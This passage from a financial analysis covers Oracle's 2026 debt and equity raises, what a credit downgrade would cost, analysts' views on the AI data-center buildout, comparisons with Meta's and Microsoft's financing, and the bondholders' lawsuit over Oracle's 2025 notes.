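|---|---|---|---|
| Term loan | $5.1 billion | 1.125% to 1.625% (1.35% in May 2026) | $14 million |
| Credit line, undrawn in May 2026 | Up to $10 billion | 0.875% to 1.50% | $63 million if fully drawn |

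Even together, the two maximum increases total less than 2% of the interest Oracle paid in FY2026. The credit line's figure is also based on a rise from the lowest margin to the highest, but Oracle's margin probably didn't start at the lowest.

New borrowing would be a bigger problem. Oracle has $10.1 billion of debt to repay in FY2028 and expects to refinance at least some of it. If a junk rating raised its interest rate by 2 percentage points, refinancing the whole amount would cost an extra $202 million a year. The increase might be smaller, since investors have been charging Oracle junk-like yields for months. Oracle could also lose access to commercial paper, short-term debt that companies renew every few weeks or months. It had only $1.5 billion of this outstanding in May and could repay it from cash.

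The effects of a downgrade on Oracle's other contracts are the hardest to predict. In its annual report, Oracle warned that a downgrade could affect the terms or availability of data center leases, make it ineligible to work with certain customers, and oblige it to provide more collateral or letters of credit. It did not say which contracts have such clauses or how much collateral they could require. For example, if every developer behind the $288 billion of future leases demanded one year's rent as security, Oracle would have to provide about $17 billion, close to the lower estimate of the cash it will have left in May 2027.

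Developers' own financing can depend on Oracle's rating too. Ranganathan reports that $14 billion of debt for the Michigan data center is explicitly linked to it. A downgrade could therefore make new sites more expensive for developers, who would try to pass the cost on to Oracle in rent. (Blue Owl, which had declined to back the Michigan project, told Reuters that its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt.)

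## What analysts, critics and bondholders said the raise showed

People who followed Oracle in February 2026 mostly agreed about what it had done but disagreed about what it meant. Some thought Oracle's finances were under control because it could raise $30 billion in a week. Others disagreed because it chose to sell stock after the price had halved. They also disagreed about whether Oracle's experience held lessons for Meta, Microsoft and the other companies building AI data centers. Several of those companies raised large sums later in the year, so some of the claims can be checked.

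### The argument that Oracle had been disciplined

Dan Ives, a Wedbush Securities analyst who is usually optimistic about technology companies, saw the raise as a sign of commitment. In a note quoted by Axios, he wrote that Oracle was "doubling down on its AI efforts" and meant to remain a major player in a "fourth Industrial Revolution". Few critics would have disputed Oracle's commitment, but it does not show that the investment is a good one.

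Yuri Seliger and Sohyun Marie Lee of Bank of America argued that investors tend to demand a higher yield when they don't know whether a company will borrow $25 billion or $60 billion in a year. Oracle removed that uncertainty by naming a figure and planning a single sale. According to Lichtenberg and Roytburg, Seliger and Lee thought this was "supportive for the broader market" as well as for Oracle. They also thought investors had already allowed for up to $300 billion of borrowing by hyperscalers, so only much larger sales would upset the market.

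Tom Murphy, who runs investment-grade credit at the fund manager Columbia Threadneedle, told IFR that the plan gave Oracle "a runway for the year". He said investors would then have to work out how much more Oracle needed.

Oracle sold more bonds in November, about nine months after the February raise, so investors had not really known how much it would borrow in 2026. Lichtenberg and Roytburg had written that Bank of America's note credited Oracle with "absolute certainty" about its borrowing. That was too strong, because Oracle was free to change its plan.

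Oracle's total debt offers better evidence of discipline. In February, analysts expected it to reach almost $300 billion by the end of the decade, IFR reported. Oracle owed about $135 billion after the November sale. But its October cap covers only new bonds, not leases or credit from suppliers, so it shows restraint in just one kind of borrowing.

Bank of America's prediction about the wider market was less accurate. Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft sold $182.0 billion of notes in the United States between January and the end of October 2026, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). That was nearly twice the $93.3 billion they sold in all of 2025. Oracle's November notes brought the total to $192 billion. Bonds in other currencies would increase it (Amazon alone borrowed €14.5 billion in March), but it was probably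 still well short of $300 billion. Even so, Meta paid higher spreads in April than it had six months earlier, so lenders must have been worried about something besides the volume of new bonds.

### The argument that Oracle had been forced to sell shares

IFR called Oracle the first of the hyperscalers "to blink on the public equity side". Companies generally avoid selling stock when they think the price is too low, and Oracle's shares had lost half their value in under five months. Oracle went ahead anyway, which suggests it could not have borrowed the full amount and kept its credit rating.

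Critics also objected to where the money was going. Lichtenberg and Roytburg pointed out that OpenAI had promised to spend over $1 trillion but had only about $20 billion of revenue. Oracle was asking its shareholders to help pay for data centers whose main customer, OpenAI, depended on money from its own investors to pay Oracle.

The critics were right that Oracle had less choice than its rivals, but that doesn't mean selling shares was a mistake. The price was even lower by November, so existing shareholders would have been better off if Oracle had sold that stock in February. Nobody could have been sure of that at the time, when the price had just fallen 17% in a week.

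Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Its shares dropped 12% after it disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its future cloud growth, Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported. OpenAI's estimated share of Oracle's backlog in November was about the same. But Oracle would be hurt more if OpenAI stopped paying, because Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, AAA, and could cover the loss from its other businesses.

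### Is Oracle an early warning?

In October 2025, Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management told Fortune that each morning she checked the price of insuring Oracle's debt. If people started to worry about Oracle's ability to pay, she said, it would be "an early indication to us that people are getting nervous".

Shalett reasoned that Oracle had the most debt for its size among the large builders, so it would get into trouble first if AI earned less than expected. Investors who began to doubt AI would therefore want protection against an Oracle default before they worried about Microsoft or Alphabet. Credit default swaps also trade daily, while companies publish accounts only four times a year. She was describing a way to measure how worried investors were, not predicting that Oracle would default.

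Dubitsky made a stronger claim in December 2025, writing that history might reveal Oracle as "patient zero, should the AI bubble burst". The metaphor implies that Oracle would cause some of the trouble elsewhere.

Dubitsky cited November reports that the $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter in New Mexico was trading at 90 cents on the dollar. If the banks sold all of it at that price, they would lose $1.8 billion and might then lend less to developers unconnected to Oracle. Dubitsky also argued that OpenAI was "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". OpenAI could not have borrowed as cheaply itself, so it got its data centers through Oracle. If Oracle could no longer borrow on good terms, OpenAI and the companies that build products on its models might struggle to get computing power.

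Other commentators thought Oracle was too unusual to reveal much about the rest of the industry. Peck called it the weakest hyperscaler. In *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*, Ehsan (2026) contrasted Oracle with Alphabet, which has more cloud customers and a profitable older business to pay for expansion.

Those who saw Oracle as an early warning expected stronger companies to need shareholders' money later too, or to face stricter lenders, while those who saw it as a weak company in a strong industry expected its rivals to carry on as before.

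### Meta also turns to shareholders

On 26 October 2026, Meta announced a plan to raise up to $95 billion by selling stock, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026). The plan combined the two methods Oracle had announced in February with a large one-time sale of common stock. The last row of the table compares each plan with the company's capital expenditure forecast for the year.

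| | Oracle, February 2026 | Meta, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory convertible stock | $5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Common stock in one offering | None | $22.5 billion |
| At-the-market program | Up to $20 billion | Up to $60 billion |
| Total | Up to $25 billion | Up to $95 billion |
| Total as a share of forecast spending | 50% | 66% to 70% |

Meta (2026) set the terms for the convertible and the common stock on the same day. The rest of the raise would come later. Meta might start its at-the-market program in early 2027, and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* that it would consist of nonvoting shares, a type Meta had created only a week before. Meta sold the $22.5 billion of common stock through forward sale agreements, which normally bring in no money until the company delivers the shares, so it had less cash in hand that autumn than the headline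 figure suggests.

The potential buyers of Meta's stock included three of its suppliers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had together expressed nonbinding interest in buying up to $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). A chip company that invests in one of its biggest customers may get the money back in orders, so its interest is weaker evidence of confidence than a pension fund's would be.

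Meta's plan is evidence against the view that only a weak company would need shareholders to pay for AI data centers. Meta's debt was less than one year's EBITDA, while Oracle's was more than four years' worth. Meta could probably have borrowed much more without endangering its credit rating, but it still decided to sell far more stock than Oracle had planned to sell in February. Oracle turned to shareholders first, but eight months later that no longer looked like a sign of unusual weakness.

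### Microsoft borrows for much less than Oracle

Three days after Meta's announcement, Microsoft sold $25 billion of notes. It was its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years, according to Azhar (2026) in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*. Atkins reported that Microsoft had spent more than $50 billion on capital expenditure in its latest quarter and expected to spend about $170 billion in its fiscal year.

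Oracle set the terms of its own $10 billion of notes four days later, so the two sales make for an unusually good comparison.

| Length of loan | Microsoft, 29 October | Oracle, 2 November | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 years | 5.20% | 7.45% | 2.25 |
| About 10 years | 5.55% | 8.00% | 2.45 |

On $10 billion of ten-year debt, Oracle would pay $245 million a year more than Microsoft.

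Microsoft's sale also helps to explain why Oracle's interest rates rose so much during 2026. Microsoft's ten-year notes had a spread of 65 basis points, so the matching Treasury bond yielded about 4.90%. In February, Oracle's ten-year notes paid 5.70% with a spread of 145 basis points, which puts the Treasury yield at about 4.25%. Oracle's ten-year rate therefore rose by 2.30 percentage points between February and November, and 0.65 of that came from higher Treasury yields, which affect every borrower. The other 1.65 points came from Oracle's spread, which more than doubled to about 310 basis points. (This assumes that Treasury yields barely moved between the Thursday of Microsoft's sale and the Monday of Oracle's.)

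Microsoft, by contrast, paid a smaller spread than the 85 basis points on its ten-year notes in 2017. Investors ordered more than four times as many notes as it was selling, according to the Swedish news report *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026).

Lenders showed some reluctance. The spread on a Microsoft bond due in 2057 widened by about 15 basis points during October, to 74, and Microsoft paid a spread of 95 on its new 30-year notes. Part of that gap may be because the older bond has a lower interest rate and trades well below its face value. The banks first suggested a spread of up to 135 basis points on the 40-year notes, about the same as on similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft has a higher credit rating than either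 company, so it would normally expect to pay less. After the sale, the spreads on the new notes widened by 2 or 3 basis points as disappointing results from Amazon and Intel unsettled investors.

InternetUA also reports that in late October, default insurance cost 116 basis points for Meta's debt and about 275 for Oracle's. Even Meta's price was higher than the 80 basis points that investors had paid to insure Oracle's debt in mid-November 2025, when they were already worried about Oracle.

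Shalett's indicator seems to have shown the direction of investors' mood reasonably well, since they became nervous about Oracle first and about stronger companies later. This is only one episode, though, and rising interest rates or bad news about OpenAI could have worried investors in all these companies independently of Oracle. Oracle was a poor guide to how far the nervousness would spread. Its rivals sold $157 billion of notes in the first ten months of the year, and the best of them still borrowed cheaply.

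There is less support for Dubitsky's idea that Oracle's problems would spread to others. Spreads on data center debt jumped after Oracle's force majeure notice in September, but the jump had partly reversed by evening, and Meta and Microsoft had no trouble finding buyers a month later. However, Dubitsky predicted this only if the AI bubble burst, so a year in which investors kept lending doesn't refute the prediction.

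### What a successful sale of securities can prove

Commentators who called the raise a test of the AI buildout often treated three claims as one: that companies can raise the money, that the investment will earn more than it costs, and that demand for AI computing is real. Oracle's debt and equity sales are good evidence that it could raise the money, but much weaker evidence about returns and almost none about demand.

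The hypothetical site from earlier sections shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Oracle spends $20 billion on chips and rents them out for five years. The second column assumes that competition forces Oracle to charge 20% less. The annual return is the interest rate at which the site would break even if Oracle borrowed the $20 billion.

| | Full price | 20% lower price |
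|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | All | All |
| Customer's payments per year | $7.0 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Rent and running costs per year | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cash left per year | $5.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Gain over five years, after paying for the chips | $7.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Annual return | 11.6% | 0.8% |

Demand is equally strong in both columns, since customers are using every chip. Oracle could raise the money in both cases because lenders know it can repay them out of its database business. But in the second column, the site earns 0.8% a year on money that cost Oracle an average of 5.8% in February and 7.8% in November, so the investment loses money.

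Buyers of Oracle's common stock care more about returns than lenders do, but the price they paid is better evidence of what they expected than the fact that they bought. Investors will buy shares in a company with doubtful plans if the shares are cheap enough. Those who bought at $116 in November may have thought that the data centers would earn very little and that the rest of Oracle was worth more than $116 a share.

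Oracle could spend the money on things other than data centers, so investors were not necessarily judging the data centers. Microsoft could do the same, since its stated uses included working capital and debt repayment, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle's $10B Stock, $10B Notes and Microsoft's $25B Notes Total $45B* (2026).

Customers' behavior is better evidence of demand. By the end of August 2026, they had given Oracle $16 billion in long-dated prepayments and were using nearly all of its GPUs. A customer who pays years in advance probably expects to need the computing power. High usage is slightly weaker evidence because it also reflects how slowly companies can build data centers. Jonathan Koomey, a data center researcher, told Fortune that "the world of atoms" doesn't move as fast as the world of bits. Prices and usage might both fall once the data centers under construction are finished.

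The claims are hardest to separate in OpenAI's case, because it pays for some of its computing with investors' money. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Oracle could lose demand that had looked real when the contract was signed, even if people used ChatGPT as much as before.

### The bondholders' lawsuit

On 14 January 2026, about two weeks before Oracle announced its plan, the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, one of Oracle's bondholders, sued on behalf of everyone who had bought the $18 billion of notes Oracle issued in September 2025. The defendants are Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz, its chief accounting officer Maria Smith and 16 banks that sold the notes, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

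The bondholders mainly allege that Oracle knew in September that it would need much more debt and didn't tell them. They point to the $38 billion of loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, which became public seven weeks after the sale. Their notes then fell in value and began to trade like the debt of lower-rated companies.

Oracle declined to comment on the suit in January, but its most obvious defense is the warning in the offering documents that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". Buyers knew that Oracle might borrow more and that the notes did not prevent it. They could also have read about the $300 billion OpenAI contract two weeks before the sale and guessed that Oracle would need a lot of money to carry it out.

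The bondholders reply that the word "may" was itself misleading because it makes borrowing that a company already plans look like a mere possibility. In *Complaint for Violations of the Securities Act of 1933* (2026), they also argue that securities rules required Oracle to disclose known events likely to make its past results a poor guide to the future, and to adequately describe the most significant risks of the notes.

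The bondholders' case is weaker because developers, not Oracle, borrowed the $38 billion. The bondholders can answer that the loans depended on Oracle's promise to pay rent, and that Oracle had to find billions more for chips. Oracle's sale of $25 billion of notes in February shows that it needed more debt, but doesn't show what it was planning in September.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, the bondholders generally have to show only that the offering documents contained an important misstatement or omission, Ehsan explained. Unlike in a fraud case, they don't have to prove that Oracle meant to mislead anyone. Oracle can't escape liability by showing that it was careful, though its officers and banks can.

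The bondholders suing Oracle have not said how much money they want. Their paper losses were more than $1 billion in early February. Oracle's bonds fell much further later in the year, but this should not increase the damages by much, if at all, because the Act generally measures a buyer's loss as the price paid minus the bond's value when the suit began. Oracle can reduce the amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall, such as a general decline in technology companies' debt. A payment of $1 billion would be about 3% of Oracle's operating cash flow in FY2026.

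The bondholders later expanded their case to include OpenAI. They now also allege that the offering documents hid Oracle's "heavy dependence" on building data centers for a single customer. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that a pension fund's complaint over Oracle notes included a more specific allegation, that OpenAI's finance chief had privately doubted whether OpenAI could pay for all the computing it had ordered. This allegation would presumably help the bondholders most if they could show that Oracle knew about the doubts before it sold the notes.

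On 2 December 2026, Justice Andrew Borrok of the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court, refused to dismiss the case. Borrok wrote, according to a reading of the decision cited by Ehsan, that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" by attributing the jump in its backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts". The OpenAI contract, at its reported value, would account for roughly 95% of that jump.

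The ruling doesn't establish that Oracle misled anyone, and nobody has yet tested the evidence. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would then have a valid claim. Oracle had not commented by the following morning, and its shares fell only 1.9% on the day of the ruling.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Ehsan thought this was a bigger risk for shareholders than the damages, because it could make details of the OpenAI contract public.
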